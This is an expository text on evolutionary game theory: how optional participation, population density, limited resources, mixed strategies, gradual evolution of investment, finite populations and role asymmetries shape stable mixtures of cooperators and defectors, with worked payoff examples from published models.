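Suppose five individuals, chosen at random, can each join a linear public goods game. Each cooperator who joins contributes 1, the total triples, and all who joined share it equally. Those who decline, called loners, get 1 each. If only one individual wants to join, there is no game and that individual also gets 1.

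A contributor gets back 0.6 times their contribution in a group of five, 0.75 times in a group of four, exactly what they put in in a group of three, and 1.5 times in a pair. Groups of four and five therefore face a social dilemma, while in a pair everyone does best by contributing.

Even in pairs, defectors still earn 1 more than the cooperators in their own group. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. But if half of those who join cooperate, cooperators in pairs average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. This is Simpson's paradox again, but here it arises from group size, because each contributor keeps a larger share of what they produce when fewer others divide it.

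Let z be the share of loners in the population. With groups of up to N and a multiplier of r, averaging over all the group sizes that can arise gives a payoff gap between cooperators and defectors of

r(1 − zᴺ) / [N(1 − z)] − 1 − (r − 1)z^(N − 1)

With N = 5 and r = 3, the gap is −0.4 when everyone joins, zero when about 46% are loners and +0.18 when 70% are. The ratio of cooperators to defectors doesn't appear in the formula, so the feedback depends on changes in the share of loners. If that share stayed constant, cooperators would have no advantage from being rare, just as in the ordinary linear game.

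Defectors make joining a group unattractive. Each contribution costs 1 and produces 3, a net gain of 2 for the group, so members earn on average twice the fraction who contribute. Joining therefore beats the loner's payoff of 1 only when more than half of those who join cooperate.

These two conditions produce a cycle. Suppose almost everyone joins and most of them cooperate. Groups are large, so defectors gain on cooperators. Once fewer than half of those who join cooperate, staying out yields a higher payoff and loners spread. When loners exceed 46% of the population, groups are small enough for cooperators to gain on defectors. Eventually more than half of those who join cooperate again, loners decline, groups grow, and defectors regain their advantage.

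All three types earn the same when 46% of the population are loners, 27% are cooperators and 27% are defectors. Under the replicator dynamics, the population circles this point in a closed loop rather than settling there. A disturbance moves it to a larger or smaller loop, and it doesn't return to the original one, so cooperators and defectors coexist without forming a stable mixture.

The cycle also leaves nobody better off than a loner on average. Each type's share returns to where it began over a complete cycle, so no type can have earned more than another on average. Since loners always earn 1, cooperators and defectors must average 1 too. If everyone joined and cooperated, each player would earn 2.

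The cycle does not require assortment, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be in small groups and meet the same mix of partners there. But it does require that some groups not face a dilemma. If the multiplier is below 2, a player does better by not contributing even in a pair, so defectors increase relative to cooperators whatever the share of loners, and eventually everyone opts out. Optional participation therefore cannot sustain cooperation if every possible encounter is a prisoner's dilemma.

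*The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* (Beraldo and Sugden, 2014) models a game in which two anonymous players have the option to stay out. This game too departs from a strict prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from mutual cooperation varies at random and sometimes exceeds what a defector gets from a cooperator. The option to stay out limits how common cheating becomes, and the occasional high payoffs from mutual cooperation then make cooperating worthwhile.

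### Testing the cycle

Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski tested optional participation in *Volunteering leads to rock–paper–scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (2003). Their participants chose anonymously over many rounds whether to contribute, defect or stay out. The researchers manipulated the record of choices participants saw to make one of the three options appear the most common.

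The most frequent choice soon became staying out when defectors seemed most common, cooperating when loners seemed most common, and defecting when cooperators seemed most common, as the model predicts. Cooperation also remained substantial on average, whereas it usually falls almost to zero in public goods experiments where everyone must take part.

The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to what others seem to be doing. It is less direct evidence about evolution, because the same individuals switched between all three options, whereas in the model types with higher payoffs replace the others. Participants also played repeatedly, although anonymity kept them from rewarding or punishing particular people.

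Another objection is that suitable games may be uncommon. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd argued in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?* (2009) that the benefits of opting out depend on special assumptions about payoffs. They were disputing the further claim that people who punish defectors can spread from low numbers if participation is optional. Sigmund takes the more favourable view that coercion emerges more easily in voluntary ventures than in compulsory ones.

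Mathew and Boyd examine the assumption that participants use up each other's share of the good. Suppose instead that each contribution gives every participant 0.6, however many there are, as when a warning reaches everyone equally. A contributor who gives up 1 then has a net loss of 0.4 whether the group has two members or five, so shrinking the group doesn't reduce the loss.

Economies of scale can remove the advantage as well, because cooperators gain little from being in a small group if two people can't produce much of the good together. Opting out must also yield more than being in a group of defectors, or loners would never replace defectors. An activity such as gathering food may meet this condition, but it is harder to meet if the shared project is defence against an attack that would harm even those who opted out.

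### Smaller populations, smaller groups

Groups can also shrink because there are fewer individuals to fill them. Hauert, Miranda Holmes and Michael Doebeli developed this idea in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (2006). In their model, higher payoffs let the population grow, defection makes it decline, and individuals fill only some of the available places.

The payoff gap is the same as in the model with loners, except that z is now the share of empty places. With five places per group and a multiplier of 3, cooperators earn more than defectors when more than 46% of places are empty. When there are too many defectors, births fall and the population shrinks, so groups become smaller and cooperators gain the advantage. As cooperators spread, the population recovers and defectors regain the advantage.

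Suppose individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their payoff multiplied by the share of empty places, and die at a rate of 0.44. When 46% of places are empty and half of the individuals cooperate, births balance deaths, and cooperators and defectors earn the same. Unlike the balance with loners, this mixture is stable, because a growing population directly limits its own growth by filling the empty places, which dampens the cycle.

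The mixture survives small losses, but a large enough crash still drives the population extinct. In a very sparse population, most individuals have nobody to play with and earn close to nothing, so deaths exceed births whatever the share of cooperators.

As with loners, individuals meet at random, so there is no assortment. The mechanism needs groups in which contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in. Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli found that it fails when individuals play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The game needs two players, so a pair cannot shrink. Cooperators therefore never gain an advantage, and defectors drive the population to extinction.

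Another limitation is that the model allows only full cooperators and full defectors. Kalle Parvinen let contributions change by small steps in *Adaptive dynamics of cooperation may prevent the coexistence of defectors and cooperators...* (2010). If the multiplier is low, selection keeps replacing individuals with others who contribute slightly less, until the population becomes too sparse to sustain itself and dies out.

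With a higher multiplier, gradual evolution leads everyone to make the same intermediate contribution. In the example above, each individual would contribute half. This population has the same density and produces as much as the mixture of cooperators and defectors, but it contains neither type. Parvinen found that such a population could split into high and low contributors only if benefits rose at an increasing rate over some range, and even then the split could end in extinction.

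The original mixture can still be stable as long as only two types exist, but the objection shows that this result depends on why there are only two. There may be no intermediate form between a bacterium that makes an enzyme and one that has lost the gene for it, whereas an animal can usually put in a little less effort.

### Less to steal

In *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations mediated by limiting resources*, Requejo and Camacho (2012) obtained a stable mixture in pairwise encounters, where changes in group size cannot sustain it. In their model, individuals collect resources from the environment, divide in two when their store exceeds a threshold, and die at random. Defectors pay a cost to steal from whomever they meet. Cooperators don't steal, so cooperation here means restraint, as it does for doves.

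Suppose a thief spends 240 units to steal 400. Against a cooperator, a defector gains 160 and the cooperator loses 400. Two defectors steal equal amounts from each other, so each loses the 240 they spent. So T = 160, R = 0, P = −240 and S = −400, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

These payoffs apply only if the victim has at least 400 units. A thief who meets a poorer cooperator takes whatever the cooperator has. When defectors become more common, they rob each cooperator more often, so the average theft yields less. Cooperators also suffer, because those with smaller stores take longer to reach the threshold for dividing. A stable mixture is possible if the falling yield hurts defectors more than the robberies hurt cooperators.

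Requejo and Camacho roughly estimate the proportions of the mixture. If the threshold is 1,000 and cooperators' stores are spread evenly between zero and that level, 40% of cooperators have less than 400, and those have 200 on average. A theft then yields an average of 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 200 = 320. Requejo and Camacho take this as the yield when almost everyone cooperates and assume that the yield is proportional to the share of cooperators, x, so the average yield is 320x.

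| Share of cooperators | Average yield of a theft | Cost of a theft | Net gain from stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 288 | 240 | +48 |
| 75% | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 50% | 160 | 240 | −80 |

Defectors therefore spread when more than 75% of the population cooperates and decline when less does. The calculation assumes that individuals die much less often than they meet. If deaths are more frequent, defectors can make a small net gain from stealing at equilibrium, because they lose larger stores when they die.

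In Requejo and Camacho's simulations, the yield rises with the share of cooperators, though a curve fits better than a straight line. Mixtures are stable at every death rate they tried, whatever the initial share of cooperators, but only some combinations of costs and rewards produce them. Cooperators and defectors coexist when a theft costs 660 and takes up to 970. If it takes at most 670 at the same cost, cooperators take over, because even a small shortage makes stealing unprofitable.

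Requejo and Camacho describe this as the first stable mixture in a well-mixed population whose game is not a snowdrift game. Partners meet at random and nobody recognises or avoids anyone, so there is no hidden assortment. Their description of the game needs qualifying, though. The costs and intended rewards always form a prisoner's dilemma, but selection acts on what defectors actually obtain. At the mixture, stealing brings no net gain on average, so neither type has an advantage. Defectors gain by robbing well-supplied cooperators and lose by robbing poor ones, but they can't tell the two apart before incurring the cost, so the losses cancel out the gains.

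## Does the mixture consist of two types or of individuals who randomise?

The equations give the share of cooperation in a population, but not how that cooperation is divided among individuals. In a snowdrift game with b = 7 and c = 4, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 5, S = 3 and P = 0, so x* = 3/(3 + 2), or 60% cooperation. It could be that 60% of individuals cooperate all their lives and 40% never do. Biologists call such a stable mixture of lastingly different types a polymorphism. Everyone could instead cooperate with probability 0.6 in each encounter, which is a mixed strategy. Intermediate cases are also possible. For example, half the population could cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 30%, or 40% could always cooperate while the rest do so in one encounter out of three.

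Someone who sees each individual act only once can't tell these populations apart. In all of them, two drivers paired at random both stay in their cars 16% of the time, and the average payoff is 4.2. The comparisons between stable mixtures and universal cooperation therefore hold whatever the mixture is made of.

### Selection fixes only the average

Let p be the average probability of cooperating in a large, well-mixed population, and let q be one individual's own probability. A random partner cooperates with probability p, whether the population consists of fixed types or of randomisers. The individual therefore earns

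q[pR + (1 − p)S] + (1 − q)[pT + (1 − p)P]

which is the same as

defectors' payoff at p + q × payoff gap at p

In the example this comes to 7p + q(3 − 5p). When p is 0.6, the bracket is zero and everyone earns 4.2, whatever their q, so selection does not favour lifelong cooperators, lifelong defectors or individuals who randomise over one another. When p is below 0.6, individuals with a higher q earn more and the average q rises, while above 0.6 they earn less and it falls.

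The same reasoning applies to groups. If members join at random, the expected number of contributors among an individual's groupmates depends only on p.

Composition does affect how fast a population returns to the mixture. Under the replicator dynamics,

dp/dt = variance of q in the population × payoff gap

If everyone is a fixed type, the variance is p(1 − p), which gives the equation used for cooperators and defectors. At p = 0.5, the average rises by 12.5 percentage points per unit of time. If half the population cooperates 30% of the time and the other half 70%, the average rises by only 2 points. If everyone has the same q, the average can't change until mutation introduces variation. One of Hauert's simulations starts with 10,000 individuals who cooperate 1% of the time on average, and small mutations bring the average to the level fixed types would reach.

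*Evolutionary games* (2018) follows many mixed strategies competing in the hawk-dove game and finds that all of them persist indefinitely, provided some lie on each side of x*. The relative numbers of two strategies change only while cooperating and defecting earn different payoffs, and this difference disappears before any strategy dies out. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so only the least cooperative strategy survives.

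The final composition therefore depends on the starting one. If the population in our example begins with equal numbers of lifelong defectors, coin-tossers and lifelong cooperators, it ends with 24% defectors, 32% coin-tossers and 44% cooperators. If it begins with 80% coin-tossers and 10% of each fixed type, it ends with about 3.5% defectors, 73% coin-tossers and 23.5% cooperators. Both populations end up cooperating 60% of the time.

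Maynard Smith and Parker's proof that randomising is an ESS compares randomisers with one alternative at a time, so it does not show that they outcompete a mixture of types. If lifelong cooperators replace 10% of a population that cooperates with probability 0.6, the average rises to 64% and the newcomers earn 0.08 less than the others. If lifelong cooperators replace 6% of the population and lifelong defectors replace 4%, the average stays at 60% and all three types earn the same. *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* (Orzack and Hines, 2005) therefore distinguishes an evolutionarily stable strategy from an evolutionarily stable state, which is a property of the whole population. Fisher's equal sex ratio is ambiguous in the same way, because it could come from parents who each have both sons and daughters, or from some parents who have only sons and others who have only daughters.

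### What may break the tie

When payoffs are exactly equal, a very small advantage is enough to decide the composition.

One source of small advantages is finite population size. In a small population of fixed types, chance keeps pushing the share of cooperators away from x*. An individual who cooperates with probability x* then earns more than the population average by

(S − P + T − R)(x* − p)²

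which is never negative. In the example, this individual gains 0.05 whether cooperation has drifted down to 50% or up to 70%. Random disturbances therefore favour randomisers.

But a small population also helps fixed types, because nobody can meet themselves. In a population of 60 lifelong cooperators and 40 lifelong defectors, each cooperator can meet 40 defectors, but each defector can meet only 39. This difference helps the fixed types because cooperating is the better choice against a defector. It raises their average payoff by about 0.012 in the example, and randomisers get no such benefit.

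Orzack and Hines found that finite population size has some effects that favour a single mixed strategy and others that work against it. These effects are of the same order of magnitude, so neither kind clearly dominates. In their simulations, populations evolved to a single mixed strategy much less often than earlier work had reported. The probability of doing so depended on population size, how individuals competed and which strategies were present at the start.

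Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, also argue that selection distinguishes subtly between the two kinds of population, and that the ESS framework has important limitations for this question. Their models include selection that fluctuates over time and a hawk-dove game in a finite population.

A fluctuating environment can give randomisers a large advantage. Suppose one form of an organism doubles its numbers in wet years and halves them in dry years, while another form does the reverse. After one wet year and one dry year, a lineage that produces only one form is back where it began, but a lineage that produces equal numbers of each grows by 25% every year. Biologists call this bet-hedging. A mixture of two fixed types doesn't get this benefit, because neither lineage grows. The benefit doesn't depend on what others do, so randomising is not in itself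 evidence of negative frequency dependence.

Being able to both cooperate and defect may lower an individual's payoff, which favours fixed types. If it lowers the payoff by 0.01, randomisers in the example earn 4.19 at the mixture and fixed types earn 4.20. Lifelong cooperators and lifelong defectors then both spread until no randomisers are left. Individuals also do best to stick to one role if shovelling becomes easier with practice, which is one possible origin of lasting personality differences.

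Genetics can also affect whether the mixture consists of two types or of randomisers. Maynard Smith's ESS treats offspring as copies of their parent, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes and may make some mixtures impossible. Suppose a gene has two versions and only individuals with both cooperate. With random mating, these individuals can never exceed half of the population, so a stable mixture with 60% lifelong cooperators is impossible. A mutation that made some of the others cooperate occasionally would then spread. Conversely, if no available mutation produces a randomiser, the population can only be a polymorphism.

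### One genotype, two behaviours

Genetically identical yeast cells can behave differently. Yeast cells prefer the sugar glucose but can also live on galactose if they switch on the GAL genes, which uses resources. When both sugars are present, some cells in a clone switch these genes on and others don't. Biologists usually explain this kind of variation as bet-hedging. Healey, Axelrod and Gore (2016), in *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population*, tested whether negative frequency dependence could explain it instead.

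Negative frequency dependence, unlike bet-hedging, predicts that cells with the genes always on and cells with them always off can each invade a population of the other when rare.

Healey and colleagues engineered a strain of each kind and mixed them at 60 starting frequencies. They grew the mixtures for 20 hours, until the sugars ran out. Each strain increased when it was rare, and the two did equally well when about 40% of the cells had the genes on.

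Both strains ate mainly glucose at first, and the "on" cells grew more slowly because they were expressing genes they hardly needed. Once glucose ran low, the "on" cells grew faster than the others by eating galactose. The more of them there were, the less galactose each one got. Adding galactose raised their share at equilibrium, and adding glucose lowered it. The effect didn't depend on the sugars running out, since it also appeared when the researchers diluted the culture with fresh food every three hours.

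As in many of the games above, the stable mixture was not the best one for the population. Populations with well over 40% "on" cells finished growing sooner.

Ordinary yeast, which randomises, could invade either engineered strain, and neither could invade it. Its advantage over the "off" strain shrank to zero as it became common, as the theory predicts for a population of randomisers facing a few fixed types. But it had an advantage over the "on" strain at every frequency, which doesn't fit the simple model. Healey and colleagues suspect that the engineered cells switched the genes on more strongly than ordinary cells do, which lowered their fitness.

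When the fixed strains evolved for about 250 generations in a mixture of both sugars, all eight populations that began as "off" cells and all eight that began as "on" cells ended up with both behaviours. The researchers then grew colonies from single cells to find out what these populations consisted of. Those that began as "off" had become polymorphisms, in which some cells bred true as "on" and others as "off", while those that began as "on" had become mainly randomisers, whose descendants did both.

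The same environment therefore produced both compositions, depending on the starting strain. Nobody yet knows why each strain evolved the composition it did. The coexistence of fixed types is strong evidence of frequency dependence in this experiment, because bet-hedging alone would not sustain both types. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary yeast randomises, since its ancestors probably didn't evolve under these laboratory conditions.

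The experiment also isn't about cooperation, because the cells were competing for two foods and neither behaviour involved a cell giving something up to help the others. Invertase, an enzyme that ordinary yeast also switches on and off, is closer to a public good because it releases sugar that neighbouring cells can eat.

### Can two types evolve from one?

Most models of cooperation assume that there are cooperators and defectors, but individuals can also vary in how much they contribute. A driver can shovel snow for ten minutes or an hour, and a cell can make a little enzyme or a lot. In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) asked whether two distinct types could evolve from a population in which everyone contributes the same amount.

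They used a continuous version of the snowdrift game. Here x stands for an individual's investment, from nothing (0) to the maximum (1), and no longer for the share of cooperators. An individual who invests x and meets a partner who invests y earns

B(x + y) − C(x)

As in the joint ventures described earlier, the benefit B depends on the total investment and the cost C only on the individual's own.

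Suppose everyone invests x and a rare mutant invests y. The mutant earns B(x + y) − C(y), while the others earn B(2x) − C(x). If the mutant invests only slightly more than the others, it does better when the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost, which means that B'(2x) is greater than C'(x). (B' and C' are the slopes of the two curves.) Such mutants then take over, and the next mutant faces a population that invests a little more. If C'(x) is the greater, investment falls in the same way. Evolution by small steps can come to rest only where

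B'(2x) = C'(x)

What happens near this point depends on the curves' second derivatives, B'' and C'', which measure how sharply the curves bend. A curve that levels off has a negative second derivative.

The population moves towards the resting point if extra investment is worthwhile below it but not above it. When everyone invests slightly more, the total in each pair rises by twice as much, so B' changes at a rate of 2B''. The population therefore approaches the resting point if 2B'' < C''.

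A single mutant changes only its own part of the total, so whether it gains by deviating from the resting point depends on B'' without the factor of two. If B'' < C'', a mutant's payoff is highest at the resting point, and every nearby mutant does worse than the residents. If C'' < B'', the payoff is lowest there, and mutants that invest slightly more or slightly less do better than the residents.

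A population can therefore evolve towards a point and then split in two once it arrives. This is called evolutionary branching, and it requires

2B'' < C'' < B''

with B'' taken at 2x and C'' at x. Since 2B'' can be less than B'' only if B'' is negative, both curves must level off. The cost curve must bend more sharply than the benefit curve, but less than twice as sharply.

### How high and low investors separate

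One of Sasaki and Okada's simulations shows this process. The benefit is B(z) = 6z − 1.4z², where z is the pair's total investment, and the cost is C(x) = 4.8x − 1.6x², where x is the individual's own investment. Branching requires C'' to lie between 2B'' and B'', which are −5.6 and −2.8 here, and C'' is −3.2. The simulation starts with 10,000 individuals who invest nothing, and each mutation changes an individual's investment by about 0.005.

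B'(2x) − C'(x) is 1.2 − 2.4x, which falls to zero at x = 0.5, so investment rises until everyone invests 0.5 and earns 2.6. A mutant that invests either 0.4 or 0.6 then earns 2.602, a tiny advantage that is still enough for both kinds to spread.

Once there are high investors (h) and low investors (l), their numbers adjust until they earn the same. With quadratic curves like these, a mutant that invests y then earns more than they do by

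½(B'' − C'')(y − h)(y − l)

In this example, ½(B'' − C'') is 0.2. The expression is negative if y is between l and h, and positive if y is outside that range. Individuals who invest slightly more than the high investors therefore replace them, and individuals who invest slightly less than the low investors replace the low investors. The two groups move apart until one invests the maximum and the other invests nothing.

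The population now plays an ordinary snowdrift game with T = 4.6, R = 3.2, S = 1.4 and P = 0, and half of it cooperates. Cooperators and defectors both earn 2.3, while anyone who went back to investing 0.5 would earn 2.25.

Everyone is worse off than before the split. The average investment is still 0.5, but the average payoff has fallen from 2.6 to 2.3. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback called this kind of outcome the "tragedy of the commune". *Evolution of cooperation and costly incentives in the continuous snowdrift game* (2016) likewise reports that branching by itself barely raises average cooperation and can lower the average payoff. It also describes a model in which individuals can donate to a reward fund. Donations die out in a uniform population but can evolve after the population has split, and investment and payoffs then increase sharply.

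The two groups don't have to diverge to opposite extremes. *The origin of cooperators and defectors* (Hauert 2004) gives an example with other curves in which the high investors settle at a moderate level because investing more no longer benefits them. The mathematics assumes that offspring resemble a single parent. In a sexual population, high and low investors may interbreed and keep producing intermediate offspring, which would prevent the split.

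### When cooperators and defectors merge

Conversely, Sasaki and Okada asked whether an existing mixture of full cooperators and full defectors survives when individuals can change their investment a little at a time.

A mixture of full cooperators and full defectors is often unstable when individuals can invest intermediate amounts. Take B(z) = 7z − 1.7z² and C(x) = 4.6x − x². With only full cooperation and full defection available, this is a snowdrift game with T = 5.3, R = 3.6, S = 1.7 and P = 0. Half the population cooperates in the stable mixture, and both types earn 2.65. Here B'' is −3.4 and C'' is −2, so ½(B'' − C'') is −0.7 and the formula for the mutant's advantage changes sign. Individuals who invest an intermediate amount do better than both types. One who invests 0.5 earns 2.825.

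Cooperators therefore evolve to invest less and defectors to invest more. One group may die out, but the survivors still evolve to the same resting point. In the simulation, the two groups merge into a single type that invests 0.5. Everyone then earns 3.25, which is far more than in the mixture but less than the 3.6 they would earn if all invested the maximum.

Both of these games have a stable mixture with half the population cooperating, but the mixture can evolve from a uniform population in only one of them. In the other, it collapses into a uniform population. We could not predict this difference from the ordinary snowdrift game.

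A third possibility is that a mixture of two types is stable but can't evolve by small steps. With B(z) = 4.2z − 0.3z² and C(x) = 4.6x − x², a uniform population that starts with investments below 0.5 evolves towards investing nothing, and one that starts above 0.5 evolves towards investing the maximum. A mixture of full cooperators and full defectors is still stable once it exists, because intermediate investors do worse than both. But the mixture can arise only if a mutation turns a defector into a full cooperator, or the reverse, in one jump.

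For snowdrift games with quadratic curves and a resting point between 0 and 1, the outcomes are:

| How the curves bend | A uniform population changing by small steps | Existing cooperators and defectors |
|---|---|---|
| C'' < 2B'' | Evolves to no investment or full investment | Stay distinct |
| 2B'' < C'' < B'' | Reaches the resting point, then splits | Stay distinct |
| B'' < C'' | Reaches the resting point and stays there | Merge |

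Whether the two types stay distinct therefore depends on the shape of the cost curve. In a snowdrift game B'' is negative, so if each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last, C'' is greater than B'' and the two types merge. Shovelling is probably like this, because people get tired. The types can stay distinct only if each extra unit costs less than the last, as it might for a cell that has already built the machinery for making an enzyme.

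Sasaki and Okada conclude that gradual change is more likely to merge cooperators and defectors into one type than to separate them, whereas Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback emphasise how often a uniform population splits. The two papers' mathematical results are consistent. Sasaki and Okada base their conclusion on the fact that merging occurs over a wider range of parameters, but we can't infer from this how common each kind of cost curve is in nature.

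A change in conditions can also turn one outcome into the other. If cooperating among defectors becomes more rewarding while costs stay the same, S − P grows, the benefit curve bends more sharply, and types that had split may merge again. Sasaki and Okada compare this to whitefish in European lakes, where distinct species merged after the water became richer in nutrients. This is only an analogy, since the fish aren't known to have been playing a snowdrift game.

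A coin-tosser, who invests the maximum in half of its encounters and nothing in the rest, has the same average investment as someone who always invests 0.5, but a different payoff, whether the population has split or merged. In the merged population, steady investors earn 3.25, while a coin-tosser among them would earn only about 3.08. Its average cost is slightly lower than theirs, but its average benefit is lower by a larger amount. In the split population, a coin-tosser earns 2.3, exactly as much as the cooperators and defectors. Branching can thus explain why individuals invest either the maximum or nothing, but not why each individual should make the same choice every time.

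## What can upset a stable mixture?

The analysis so far assumes that the population is effectively infinite, that partners are not also rivals, and that players look alike. Real populations can violate any of these assumptions. A small population can lose one type by chance, rivalry between partners lowers the share of cooperators, and a visible difference between players can make the mixture unstable in a population of any size.

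### Losing a type by chance

In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually disappears permanently. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how long this takes. In their model, each individual plays against everyone else. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual.

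In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, the mixture is half cooperators. For defectors to disappear, the share of cooperators has to rise from 50% to 100% against selection. At 60% cooperators, the odds that the next change adds a cooperator rather than removing one are about 1.6 to 1.8, the ratio of the two types' payoffs. At 90%, they are about 1.9 to 2.7. The chance of reaching 100% is roughly proportional to the product of the odds at every step, which is about (8/9)ᴺ for N individuals. Doubling the population doubles the number of steps and so roughly squares this product.

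The average wait therefore grows roughly as (9/8)ᴺ, and it doubles with about every six individuals added. If we count N births as one generation and start at half cooperators, Antal and Scheuring's model gives these waits:

| Population size | Generations until one type is lost | Chance that defectors are the type lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 47% |
| 20 | 81 | 86% |
| 50 | About 2,000 | Over 99.9% |
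| 100 | About 500,000 | Over 99.9% |

If the two types always earned the same, an evenly split population of 100 would lose one of them after about 70 generations. With 1,000 individuals, the snowdrift mixture would last more than 10⁵⁰ generations.

These figures assume that the game alone determines who reproduces. Suppose instead that each individual's fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of its payoff. The stable mixture is still half cooperators, but selection pulls the population back to that mixture much more weakly, and the wait doubles only once for about every 31 individuals added.

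### Which type disappears

If one type dies out from a mixture that contains equal numbers of both, it is nearly always the defectors, because selection favors the last few cooperators much more strongly than the last few defectors. A lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2, an advantage of 50%, whereas a lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 while they earn almost nothing.

McLoone, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model*, found that which type eventually takes over a large population depends only on c/b. Cooperators almost surely take over when c/b is below about 0.796 and die out when it is above. This threshold comes from a continuous approximation of the step-by-step process, and Antal and Scheuring's formula gives a slightly higher one, about 0.82. Under either threshold, cooperators eventually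 take over even in some games whose stable mixture is only 35% cooperators.

McLoone and colleagues suggest that this could explain high levels of cooperation in nature and casts doubt on how much the usual models explain. In many games, though, one type would take so long to take over that the eventual winner doesn't matter. With b = 3 and c = 2, a population of 1,000 would stay at the mixture for longer than any species has existed. Their suggestion is more plausible when c is small relative to b. If b = 10 and c = 1, the mixture contains about 95% cooperators, so a population of 1,000 has only about 53 defectors, and it takes about 500 more individuals to double the wait. In their 100-generation simulations, populations of 1,000 or more stayed close to the predicted mixture.

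Mutation can bring back a type that has disappeared, so how soon it returns matters more than whether it disappears. Suppose one birth in 1,000 produces the type opposite to its parent's. About a third of new defectors in a population of cooperators leave enough descendants to restore the mixture. In a population of 20, a successful defector therefore takes about 150 generations to appear, which is longer than the mixture lasts. In a population of 100, it takes only 30 generations, while the mixture lasts 500,000.

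*Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2006) calculates how much of the time a population with mutation spends at each share of cooperators. When the types have equal fitness, the population is mostly mixed if the mutation rate is above 1/(N + 2) and mostly uniform if it is below. In the snowdrift game, selection also favours whichever type is rare, so a population can stay mixed at lower mutation rates. But mutation in both directions pulls the population towards equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. In a simulated population of 200 with b = 1, c = 0.25 and a mutation rate of 1%, the share of cooperators stayed near the predicted 86% under strong selection, but moved close to one half when the game's weight in fitness was only 1%.

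### Populations that grow and shrink

Antal and Scheuring's model keeps the population at a fixed size, however low its members' payoffs are. *Stochastic game dynamics under demographic fluctuations* (Huang, Hauert and Traulsen, 2015) lets the size vary. Individuals reproduce at a constant rate, and competition between pairs kills some of them. The risk of death is inversely proportional to the payoff.

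In one example, a snowdrift game with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0.05, about 964 cooperators coexist with 18 defectors on average. Chance is much more likely to eliminate 18 individuals than 964, so the defectors are usually the ones that disappear. The cooperators then settle at about 1,000. If the cooperators disappeared instead, only about 50 defectors could sustain themselves, and a population that small would be much more likely to die out.

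The replicator dynamics would give 47% cooperators with these payoffs, not 98%. The difference comes from how payoffs affect deaths. A cooperator's relative risk of death is 1 when competing with another cooperator and 2 when competing with a defector. A defector's is 0.67 when competing with a cooperator and 20 when competing with another defector. Cooperators and defectors have the same total risk when there are 54 cooperators for every defector.

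Defectors are therefore scarce largely because the payoff for mutual defection is tiny. If P were 0.25, the risk between two defectors would be 4 instead of 20, and the same model would have about 750 cooperators and 125 defectors. Chance would then be much less likely to eliminate the defectors.

### When partners are also competitors

In a large population, having few partners shifts the mixture only if one of those partners is also the individual's current competitor for reproduction. Hauert and Miękisz worked out this effect for both the snowdrift game and the donation game.

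Suppose that b = 3 and c = 2, and that a cooperator and a defector are competing. Each plays against three random partners and against the other. Against the random partners, the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by 3(1 − 2x) on average, where x is the share of cooperators. In the encounter between the two of them, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 3. The average gap over four encounters is

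[3(1 − 2x) − 2]/4 = (1 − 6x)/4

so the mixture contains one sixth cooperators instead of one half.

Hauert and Miękisz give the result for k partners in terms of r = c/(2b − c), which they call the cost-to-benefit ratio of mutual cooperation:

x* = 1 − r(k + 1)/(k − 1)

With four partners, cooperators vanish when r is above 3/5, that is, when c is more than three quarters of b. A rare cooperator then gains 3(b − c) over its competitor from three encounters with other defectors, which is less than the c it loses by clearing the road for the competitor. The effect fades as the number of partners grows. When b = 3 and c = 2, cooperators vanish with three partners, but make up 39% of the population with ten and 49% with 100.

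This overlap is typical of populations in which individuals both play and compete with their neighbours. Hauert and Miękisz also found it in models that reshuffle everyone at random after each round but let individuals copy only those they have just played. In their simulations with 10,000 individuals, the standard mixture appeared when competitors did not play each other, and a mixture with fewer cooperators appeared when they did, despite the random pairing.

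### Owners and newcomers

Animals that compete for a site can often tell who was there first, so they can follow a new rule of fighting as the owner and yielding as the newcomer. Suppose each individual is the owner in half its encounters, and take the hawk-dove game with V = 2 and C = 8, where a quarter of the population are hawks and everyone earns 0.75.

An individual who follows the rule acts as a hawk half the time. Hawks and doves both earn 0.75 against the mixture, so a rule-follower does too. But when two rule-followers meet, they never fight, and one gets 2 while the other gets 0, for an average of 1. Against a rule-follower, a hawk averages −0.5 and a dove 0.5. Rule-followers therefore gain an advantage as soon as they begin to meet each other, and once everyone follows the rule, neither hawks nor doves can invade.

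The same thing happens in every game with a stable mixture. Two rule-followers average (S + T)/2 against each other. An individual who always cooperates averages (R + S)/2 against a rule-follower, which is less because T > R. One who always defects averages (T + P)/2, which is less because S > P. The rule can therefore invade the mixture because of the same two inequalities that create it.

Whether the population benefits depends on the payoffs. The rule does at least as well as universal cooperation in the four games compared earlier:

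| Game | Average payoff at the mixture | Universal cooperation | Role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard snowdrift | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Arefin and colleagues' version | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Crossroads | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

But if T = 3, R = 2.9, S = 1 and P = 0, cooperators make up 91% of the mixture and mostly meet each other, and everyone averages 2.73. The rule still invades, and the average falls to 2.

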